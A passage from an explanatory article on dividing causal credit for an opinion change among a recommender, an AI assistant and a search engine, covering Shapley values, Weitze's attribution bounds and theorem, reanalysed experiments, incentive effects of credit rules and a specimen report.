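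Each direct effect goes to the system that produced it. The other three parts are joint effects, and the analyst may share each of them in any proportion:

recommender's credit = its direct effect + λ₁ × indirect effect + λ₂ × direct interaction + λ₃ × indirect interaction.

Each λ is a fraction between 0 and 1. The assistant gets its own direct effect plus whatever remains of the joint effects. The attribution bounds are the smallest and largest credit a system can get across all choices of the three fractions.

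For the person who would have asked anyway, the recommender's share is between 4 and 10 points and the assistant's is between 6 and 12. For the person who asks only because of the clips, the recommender's share is between 4 and 16 and the assistant's is between 0 and 12. The hand-off widens both ranges because the assistant's 6-point effect now depends on the clips too. The two systems can't both be at the top of their ranges, since their shares must add up to 16.

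The last section produced four different Shapley splits for the person who asks only because of the clips. Each corresponds to a choice of fractions:

| Recommender and assistant | Recommender's share of the indirect effect | Recommender's share of the indirect interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 9 | None | Half |
| 10 and 6 | Half | Half |
| 13 and 3 | All | Half |
| 16 and 0 | All | All |

All four are therefore within the bounds. Last-touch attribution falls outside them because it would give the assistant all 16 points, and the assistant's upper bound is 12.

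### Four conditions and a theorem

Weitze also supports this way of dividing the effect with a formal argument. He proposes four conditions for a split to count as causal:

- Linearity: the Shapley value's additivity axiom holds, and changing the units of the outcome only changes the units of the shares.
- No credit for no effect: a system gets nothing if it can't come into use or if it would make no difference.
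- No blame for no harm: a system can't get negative credit if it is always helpful, in the sense that its effects are positive and don't shrink when the other system is present.
- Symmetry of causal changes: opening a route by which the clips lead to a question changes the shares in the same way as closing a route by which they prevent one.

His theorem is that a rule for dividing the whole combined effect meets all four conditions if and only if it has the form above, which assigns each direct effect to its own system and uses three fixed fractions to divide the joint effects.

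In the proof, linearity makes the recommender's credit a weighted sum of the effect of the clips alone, the effect of the assistant alone and the interaction. If only the clips have an effect, the assistant gets nothing, so the recommender must get credit for their whole effect. If only the assistant has an effect, the recommender can get credit only for changing whether the person asks, and λ₁ is the fraction it gets. If there is only an interaction, the recommender's fraction is λ₂ for people who would have asked anyway and λ₃ for people who ask because of the clips. The condition about blame keeps all three fractions between 0 and 1. Symmetry then extends the same fractions to people whom the clips discourage from asking.

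The theorem is a test of the rule for dividing credit, but the bounds are a test only of the resulting numbers. Equal division would give each system 8 points for the person who would have asked anyway, which is within both systems' bounds. But it also gives half the credit to a system that does nothing, so it isn't a causal rule. A company could therefore use these bounds to defend the number 8, but not to defend equal division.

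### Where the conditions seem too loose

The conditions give strange results for people whom the clips discourage from asking the assistant questions. Suppose a clip satisfies someone's curiosity, so they never open the assistant to ask a question they would otherwise have asked. They finish at 44, having moved 4 points. In the order of the table above, the five parts are 4, 6, −6, 6 and −6. The recommender's bounds are then −8 and 10 points, and the assistant's are −6 and 12, so the assistant could get credit for 12 points even though this person never used it.

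Part of this range makes sense. Without the clips, the person would have asked the assistant and reached 46, so it is reasonable to say that the clips lowered the rating by 2 points. The extremes come from sharing the direct interaction (6) differently from the indirect interaction (−6), although the two cancel because the person met only one system. Requiring λ₂ and λ₃ to be equal narrows the recommender's range to between −2 and 4 and the assistant's to between 0 and 6. Weitze invites analysts to add such restrictions if they can justify them, and this one seems easy to justify.

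A deeper objection is that the theorem assumes full division, as the Shapley value's efficiency axiom does. Weitze defines a decomposition as two numbers that add up to the combined effect, then asks which decompositions are causal. A rule that gave each system its direct effect and left the joint effects unassigned would meet all four conditions and fail only the requirement to add up.

### Why no experiment finds the bounds by itself

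Weitze proves that no standard experiment can determine the attribution bounds without a further assumption. He does so by describing two populations that have different bounds but produce the same results in every experiment. Here is a version with clips and an assistant:

- The clips have no effect by themselves, and the assistant can't persuade anyone who has seen them.
- Nobody asks the assistant without seeing the clips, unless researchers make them. Half the people ask after seeing the clips.
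- An answer would move half the people by 10 points if they hadn't seen the clips.

Experiments can establish all of this, but they can't show whether the people who ask after seeing the clips are the same people whom an answer would have influenced without the clips. That is a cross-world question, because it depends on how the same person would respond both with and without the clips.

| People who ask after the clips | Indirect effect | Indirect interaction | Recommender's bounds |
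|---|---|---|---|
| The people an answer would have moved | 5 | −5 | −5 to 5 |
| The other half | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0 |

Weitze addresses this by assuming that the three joint effects, averaged over the population, all have the same sign or are zero. A system's credit is then at its extremes when it gets none of the joint effects and when it gets all of them, so the bounds depend only on their total. An eligibility design, which randomizes access to each system, can measure that total with four groups. The bounds on each system's credit are its separate effect and its removal effect in the resulting table.

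If the access table is 0, 4, 6 and 16, for example, the recommender's bounds are 4 and 10. These bounds are the same whether the 6 joint points arise because the clips lead more people to ask, because they make the answers more persuasive, or both. An experiment may therefore determine the bounds without determining any split that depends on how the joint points arise.

The same-sign assumption fails if the clips lead people to the assistant but mostly repeat what it says, because the indirect effect is then positive and the interaction negative. This is quite plausible for AI systems. In the earlier experiment with three simulated platforms, most of the later platforms' influence seemed to overlap with what people had already seen. An analyst who uses the assumption needs to argue for it, since the experiment can't generally confirm it.

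With observational data, Weitze instead assumes no unmeasured common causes, as described earlier, which here includes a cross-world assumption. This combined assumption identifies the bounds even when the joint effects have different signs, but usage logs are unlikely to satisfy it.

### Two experiments, reanalyzed

Weitze estimates the bounds in two existing experiments. In one, from 2008, Ted Brader and colleagues gave people a news story about immigration that focused on either Latino or European immigrants, and measured the readers' anxiety and negative sentiment toward immigrants. Weitze treats the Latino focus as the earlier cause and anxiety as the later one, and uses the 265 people with complete records.

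In the other, researchers in Jamaica gave psychosocial stimulation, a nutritional supplement, both or neither to toddlers with stunted growth. A follow-up decades later recorded the earnings of 105 of the 129 participants.

| Cause | Lower bound | Upper bound | Combined effect of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| News framing | 0.037 | 0.156 | 0.451 |
| Anxiety | 0.295 | 0.413 | 0.451 |
| Childhood stimulation | 0.172 | 0.178 | 0.119 |
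| Nutritional supplement | −0.060 | −0.053 | 0.119 |

The figures for the news experiment are in standard deviations of sentiment, and those for the Jamaican study are in the logarithm of earnings. Both sets are averages over all participants, including those who didn't get the treatment.

An analyst who wanted to play down the framing could report 0.037, which isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, while an opponent could report 0.156, which is. Both figures come from causal rules. Although the bounds are wide, anxiety gets more credit than the framing under every rule, and its credit is significantly above zero even at the lower bound.

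The news experiment also shows how the same-sign assumption can make the range too narrow. The estimated indirect effect is 0.068 and the two interactions are −0.025 and −0.024, so these joint effects total only about 0.019. An analyst who assumed that they all had the same sign would have reported a range for the framing from 0.087 to about 0.106, but the estimated range is more than six times as wide. Weitze could use the wider range only by assuming that he had measured everything that affects both anxiety and sentiment, because anxiety was not randomized. The interaction estimates are also imprecise enough that the true interactions could be positive.

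In the Jamaican study, the researchers assigned the two treatments independently, so neither could cause the other and the true indirect effects are zero. The estimated interaction was also close to zero, at −0.003. Stimulation therefore gets nearly the same credit under any causal rule. Weitze regards this as evidence that the attribution is robust. But with only 105 people across four groups, the interaction estimate is imprecise, so the true bounds may be wider than the estimated ones.

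### Uncertainty about the answer and ambiguity in the question

Tight bounds mean that the rules agree, but the estimate can still be inaccurate. The Jamaican estimates have tight bounds, yet the combined effect of 0.119 has a *p*-value of 0.355, so the data are also compatible with no combined effect. A report on attribution can contain at least three kinds of range, each with a different remedy.

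| Reason for the range | Example | What would narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people | The lower bound for anxiety is 0.295, with a 95 percent interval from 0.197 to 0.394 | A larger sample |
| Outcomes that nobody can observe | The probability that exposure was necessary for a signature is between 0.72 and 1 | An assumption, such as that exposure never deters anyone |
| Several reasonable ways to share credit | The recommender's credit is between 4 and 10 points | A reason to prefer some ways of sharing |

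*Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (2026) derives the kind of range shown in the middle row for longer chains of causes. Every value in such a range is consistent with some causal model that fits the data. If every cause was present, the outcome occurred, and no cause ever works against the outcome, the true value is the lower limit of the range. In the petition example, that value is 0.72.

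The earlier smoking and asbestos data show how much the two lower rows of the table can differ in size. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, consider a worker who had both exposures and developed lung cancer. They assume that neither exposure ever prevents cancer or leads to the other, and then divide responsibility in four ways.

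| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes that mattered share equally | 51.8% | 45.6% | 2.7% |
| More responsibility for background vulnerability | 32.6% | 30.1% | 37.4% |
| Stricter on smoking | 61.2–62.4% | 35.2–36.5% | 2.4% |
| Stricter on the workplace | 40.2–41.4% | 56.2–57.4% | 2.4% |

Between 67 and 79 percent of such patients needed both exposures to become ill, but the data can't show the exact proportion. Under the two stricter rules, each exposure's share varies by only 1.2 percentage points across that range. Choosing a different rule can change smoking's share by about 30 points.

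Equal sharing produces a single figure because the unknown proportion cancels out. Each extra patient who needed both exposures implies one more for whom either was enough, one fewer who became ill only because of smoking and one fewer who became ill only because of asbestos. Smoking gains half the responsibility for each of the two added patients and loses full responsibility for one smoking-only patient, so its total stays the same. The result matches the Shapley value for differences in risk, divided by the total risk.

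The 51.8 percent figure therefore depends on a prior decision to share equally. Luo, Deng and colleagues say an analyst would normally choose the rule in advance, based on the legal or practical context, and they leave the question of how to choose it to others.

### Extending the bounds to three systems

Weitze's theorem covers only two causes. The natural extension to three systems with no hand-offs gives each system its separate effect and allows any division of an interaction term among the systems involved. In the running example, the recommender gets 4 to 12 points, the assistant 6 to 14 and search 2 to 4, the same ranges that the switching orders give.

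The two ranges match because no interaction term is negative. In the invented table with pair terms of 3 and a three-way term of −6, the switching orders give the recommender between 4 and 7 points. Free division gives it between −2 and 10, because the recommender could get all of the positive terms and none of the negative one, or the reverse. An analyst who reported only the range across orders would leave out many possible splits.

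Game theorists call these interaction terms Harsanyi dividends and have studied rules for sharing them. That literature is the place to start for extending the theorem. It isn't obvious that Weitze's four conditions would still pick out exactly the free divisions with three causes, or would be the right conditions.

Hand-offs make it much harder to extend the division to three systems. If the clips can lead to the assistant and either can lead to search, the algebra that gives five parts for two systems gives 33 for three, only three of which are direct effects. Gao and colleagues needed only ten parts, but they divide the effect of the exposure alone, so they leave out what the assistant and search would each have done without the exposure. They also chose their parts to avoid quantities that data can't determine. A full division among three systems would have to include those separate effects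 and deal with the quantities that data can't determine.

### Leaving the joint points undivided

The alternative, raised earlier as an objection to the efficiency axiom, is to report each interaction separately. In the running example, the report would attribute 20% of the combined effect to the recommender alone, 30% to the assistant alone, 10% to search alone, 30% to the interaction between the recommender and the assistant, and 10% to the interaction among all three.

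This list contains no rule for dividing credit, and a factorial experiment can estimate every number on it. Adding up every item that includes the recommender gives its removal effect, which is 60 percent, or 12 points. Dividing each joint item equally among its members gives the Shapley values. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for researchers who study disease, describes a similar layout that shows the separate and joint effects of two exposures together so that readers can evaluate different kinds of interaction.

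Epidemiologists also calculate how much of one exposure's effect depends on another. Suppose half the population uses the assistant, whether or not they see the clips. The recommender's average effect is then 4 + (0.5 × 6) = 7 points, and 3 of those points, or 43 percent, would disappear if nobody used the assistant. If half the population sees the clips, the assistant's average effect is 6 + (0.5 × 6) = 9 points, of which 3 points, or 33 percent, depend on the clips. Both percentages describe the same interaction, so adding them would count it twice.

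If the clips also lead people to ask questions, the recommender's effect has a third component. In the earlier mediation example, where the clips both prompted more questions and made the answers more persuasive, the recommender's 10 points consist of 4 direct points, 4 from the interaction and 2 from the extra conversations. A table based only on access would combine the last two into a 6-point interaction term, so a report should label that term "joint" unless the researchers also recorded who asked. The term's size also depends on the scale.

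Reporting the interaction separately is less helpful when it makes up most of the effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the proteins have any effect alone, so the whole benefit is joint, and each cause's attribution bounds run from 0 to 100 percent. If two AI systems had this relationship, a report of "0, 0 and 100 percent joint" would be accurate, but a court couldn't use it to divide damages between their owners.

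## Choosing a method and reporting the result

The right calculation depends on what someone will do with the answer. A company withdrawing a product, a court dividing damages and a newspaper explaining a change of opinion need different figures, even if they start from the same effect table.

### Matching the method to the purpose

| Purpose | What to calculate | Result in the running example |
|---|---|---|
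| Withdraw one system | Its removal effect, with people and the other systems free to adjust | Recommender: 12 points |
| Change several systems | The effect of the whole package | Recommender and assistant: 18 points |
| Block a hand-off | The effect that travels by that route | Clips to assistant: 6 of 16 points, leaving out search |
| Divide a fixed payment | Shares under a rule that the parties accept | Shapley values: 7.67, 9.67 and 2.67 points |
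| Explain the causes to the public | The range of credit, with the interactions | Recommender: 4 to 12 points |

The same reasoning applies to adding a system. A company launching the assistant should expect it to move people 14 points if they already have the other two systems and 6 points if they have neither.

A package of systems needs its own measurement because causes can combine in different ways. According to *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025), any one of several redundant causes is enough to affect the outcome, while a synergistic effect requires intervening on the causes together. Withdrawing one system is therefore enough to eliminate a synergistic effect, but eliminating a redundant effect requires withdrawing every system that can produce it.

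Hand-offs are harder to isolate. An analyst can measure a direct effect by holding the intermediate step constant, but Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, notes that this doesn't work for an indirect effect. He instead defines the effect that travels along chosen paths while the others operate normally, which is close to what a company wants to know before it blocks a path. A company that controls the link can often avoid the assumptions of mediation analysis by removing the button under the clips for a random half of its users and comparing the two groups' opinions.

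A fixed payment is different because somebody has to receive or pay every dollar. If the three systems' owners must together pay $600,000, they pay $230,000, $290,000 and $80,000 under the Shapley value. Under other defensible rules, the recommender's owner could pay anything from $120,000 to $360,000. Dalessandro and colleagues observe that in most real applications there is no objective truth to test an attribution against. They propose that a good system should reward each channel for its ability to change the outcome, use data from the campaign itself, and be acceptable to everyone with a stake in it. A formula can't guarantee that everyone will accept it, so the parties should agree on the rule in advance.

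Weitze recommends reporting a range when nobody yet knows what decision the figures will inform, when the best policy is too complicated to carry out, or when the audience is varied. A public report usually meets at least one of these conditions.

### The largest share may be the wrong target

In the running example, the assistant has the largest Shapley value and the largest removal effect, but withdrawing it could still be a mistake. Suppose the movement toward the road charge rests on false claims, and a regulator values each point avoided at $1 per person. Suppose also that the recommender's other uses are worth $10 a month to the person, the assistant's $30 and search's $40.

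| Withdraw | Points avoided | Value the person loses | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Recommender | 12 | $10 | $2 |
| Assistant | 14 | $30 | −$16 |
| Search | 4 | $40 | −$36 |
| Recommender and assistant | 18 | $40 | −$22 |

Withdrawing the recommender is the only option with a positive net benefit. The combinations left out of the table are worse than those in it. A regulator who mistook the recommender's Shapley value for the effect of withdrawing it would expect to avoid only 7.67 points at a cost of $10, and would leave it running.

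This illustrates Weitze's point that a decision can be clear while attribution remains ambiguous. The recommender's credit can be anything from 4 to 12 points, but the regulator doesn't need to choose a figure in that range, because the table contains no shares. Sampling error matters more, because withdrawing the recommender is not worthwhile if its removal effect is below 10 points, and with 500 people per group, the 95 percent interval for that effect runs from about 9 to 15. The regulator would learn more from adding participants than from debating how to divide the credit.

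A list of shares also leaves out options other than withdrawing a whole system. In the version of the example where the clips raise the share of people who ask the assistant from 30 to 60 percent, removing the button under the clips would prevent that rise and avoid 6 of the 16 points. If losing the button costs the person only $1, the net benefit is $5. Without search, withdrawing the recommender would avoid 10 points at a cost of $10, for no net benefit.

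### Four points or twelve

Using valid calculations, the operator can attribute 4 of the 20 points to the recommender, and a critic can attribute 12. The operator could even quote 12 points to a client who wants influence and 4 to a court.

If all three companies quote their systems' separate effects, nobody accounts for the 8 joint points. The choice of rule can also determine whether a system's credit is statistically significant, as it did for the framing in the immigration news experiment.

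Readers can check for this kind of selection by asking which other systems were running in the comparison. The operator's figure of 4 points is for people with no other system, while the critic's figure of 12 is for people who have both of the others.

Publishing the full range makes it harder to choose a convenient sharing rule, but an analyst can still choose a convenient baseline. With search left out, the recommender's range is 4 to 10 points compared with no feed, but only 1 to 4 compared with the neutral feed described earlier. A report should state the baseline next to the range, and the analyst should choose the baseline and any sharing rule before seeing the results.

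### How a credit rule changes behavior

When payment depends on credit, the companies being scored have a reason to change what they do. Ron Berman, a marketing professor at the Wharton School, models this in a 2015 working paper, an early version of *Beyond the Last Touch*. In the model, two publishers decide how many ads to show the same consumers, and the advertiser chooses how to pay the publishers. Each additional ad costs a publisher more than the one before.

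In the simplest case, every ad adds equally to sales and nobody buys without seeing one. Working through the model's formulas gives the number of ads each publisher shows, as a proportion of the number that would maximize everyone's total profit:

| How the advertiser pays | Ads per publisher |
|---|---|
| A fixed share of all sales to each publisher | 0.25 |
| A fixed price per ad | 0.50 |
| A commission divided by Shapley value | 0.50 |
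| A commission to whoever showed the last ad | 0.88 |

With fixed shares, each publisher benefits from the other's ads and so shows few of its own. Last-touch attribution makes the publishers compete for the commission, so an extra ad raises both total sales and the publisher's chance of being last. The model represents luck by multiplying each publisher's number of ads by a random number between 1 and some upper limit, and the publisher with the larger product wins. The 0.88 figure assumes an upper limit of 9. Last-touch does well here, even though it describes causation poorly, because it counteracts the publishers' tendency to show too few ads.

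Last-touch does worse when some consumers would have bought anyway and the publishers can tell who they are. If the advertiser expects half of consumers to be in this group, then by the same formulas each publisher shows 0.47 units of ads to them and 0.63 units to the people whom ads can influence. The 0.47 units earn commission but produce no sales. Knowledge at Wharton calls this a race to cheat the advertiser. If the advertiser can measure the sales that would have happened without ads, the Shapley value removes this incentive by subtracting them.

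The published version of *Beyond the Last Touch* is less favorable to last-touch. It finds that last-touch encourages too many ads and often lowers advertisers' profits, and it predicts that ad prices will fall as advertisers adopt more sophisticated methods.

The working paper looks for the same behavior in a British car-rental campaign with eight publishers. Last-touch credited the publishers with 6,030 rentals, including 3,769 for one whose methods included retargeting, or showing ads to people who had already visited the company's site. A modified Shapley calculation reassigned more than 1,000 of the 6,030 to the baseline. That number is plausible, since if people who saw ads had rented cars at the same rate as people who saw none, about 1,400 of them would have rented one. But the publishers chose whom to show ads to, so this comparison can't establish how many rentals the ads caused.

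Some of the model's assumptions fit AI systems well. Several companies influence the same person, and each knows more than an outside analyst about who was likely to change their mind anyway. Other assumptions fit badly. The model assumes that the publishers are interchangeable, that they act once and at the same time, and that neither leads people to the other's ads. An advertiser can also count sales, whereas AI companies rarely measure what their users believe.

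The model applies only where payment or liability depends on credit. In a damages case, a company with more credit would owe more, so it would have an incentive to reduce its credit rather than increase it. If courts charged whichever system a person used last, an assistant's operator could reduce its liability by ending each answer with a suggestion to search. If they charged each company for its product's removal effect, companies would gain by having their products repeat one another's arguments, because duplicated causes can have removal effects of zero. No study cited here has tested whether AI companies would respond this way, but a court or regulator should consider the possibility before adopting a rule.

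### A specimen report

The specimen below assumes a factorial experiment on the running example with 4,000 people, 500 in each of eight groups, and a standard deviation of 25 points. Its estimates equal the true effects, which real estimates would not. Estimated ranges also tend to be too wide, as Weitze shows for two causes. Taking the smallest and largest of several noisy figures exaggerates the gap between them.

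Researchers tested how much a month's access to a recommender, an assistant and a search engine changed people's agreement with the statement "Cities should charge drivers to enter the center." They randomly assigned access to each system and measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 at the end of the month. The baseline is access to none of the three systems, and all figures are averages in points.

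| Access to | Effect | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Baseline |
| Recommender | 4 | 0.9 to 7.1 |
| Assistant | 6 | 2.9 to 9.1 |
| Search | 2 | −1.1 to 5.1 |
| Recommender and assistant | 16 | 12.9 to 19.1 |
| Recommender and search | 6 | 2.9 to 9.1 |
| Assistant and search | 8 | 4.9 to 11.1 |
| All three | 20 | 16.9 to 23.1 |

The recommender and the assistant together moved people 6 points more than the sum of their separate effects (interval 1.6 to 10.4). The estimated interactions for the other two pairs were zero, give or take 4.4 points. The estimated three-way interaction was 2 points (−4.2 to 8.2), so we can't tell from this experiment whether there is one.

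*Hand-offs.* Among people with the assistant but not search, access to the recommender raised the share who asked the assistant about road charges from 30 to 60 percent. This could explain the whole 6-point interaction if a conversation has the same effect on everyone who has one. The researchers can't confirm this because they did not randomize who asked. They also did not record which searches followed from the assistant's answers.

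*Removal effects and credit.*

| System | Removal effect | Range of credit | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender | 12 (8.9 to 15.1) | 4 to 12 | 7.7 (6.0 to 9.3) |
| Assistant | 14 (10.9 to 17.1) | 6 to 14 | 9.7 (8.0 to 11.3) |
| Search | 4 (0.9 to 7.1) | 2 to 4 | 2.7 (1.0 to 4.3) |

Removal effects predict what would change if one system were withdrawn, and should not be added together. The ranges cover every way of dividing each interaction among the systems involved, but not sampling error. They would be wider if any interaction were truly negative. The Shapley values depend on the choice to divide each interaction equally, which the experiment cannot test.

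### Warning signs in other people's reports

Last-contact credit is the easiest problem to recognize, although it may appear under another name, such as "final source" or "closing interaction." A statement such as "62 percent of people used the assistant last before changing their minds" describes only the order of events.

Another sign of rescaling is removal effects that add up to exactly 100 percent. In the running example, the rescaled figures would be 40, 47 and 13 percent, which look like ordinary shares. A reader may therefore have to ask for the effects in points and for the combined effect. A removal effect of 12 points out of 20 is 60 percent, so an analyst who reports it as 40 percent has rescaled it.

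Missing combinations are harder to spot. Dalessandro and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that an analyst could coordinate a large experiment across competing advertising firms, and coordinating AI companies may be no easier. An analyst who has measured only the separate effects may fill the gaps by adding them up, which gives 10 points for the recommender and the assistant together and 12 for all three systems. This assumes that every interaction is zero. Each system's range of credit then shrinks to a single number, so the report looks unusually precise because the analyst didn't measure the combinations.

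A regression without interaction terms can hide the same problem even when no group is missing. Fitted to all eight groups in the running example, it gives the recommender 7.5 points, the assistant 9.5 and search 2.5. Although these estimates seem reasonable, comparing the model's predictions with the measured averages would reveal the mistake. The model predicts a rating of 38 for people with no system and 57.5 for people with all three, but the actual ratings are 40 and 60.

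The last sign is an average share presented as a fact about one person, as in "the assistant caused 48 percent of her change of opinion." If only 60 percent of people with access to the clips and the assistant ever ask it about road charges, the statement is false for the other 40 percent. *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* (2026) distinguishes predicting the effects of an intervention from finding the causes of an outcome that has already occurred, which can lead to contrasting conclusions. *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* derives direct and indirect effects for people with a given complete record of what they saw and did, but the answer is generally still an interval. For a single plaintiff, an analyst should report that interval and its assumptions instead of the average share.
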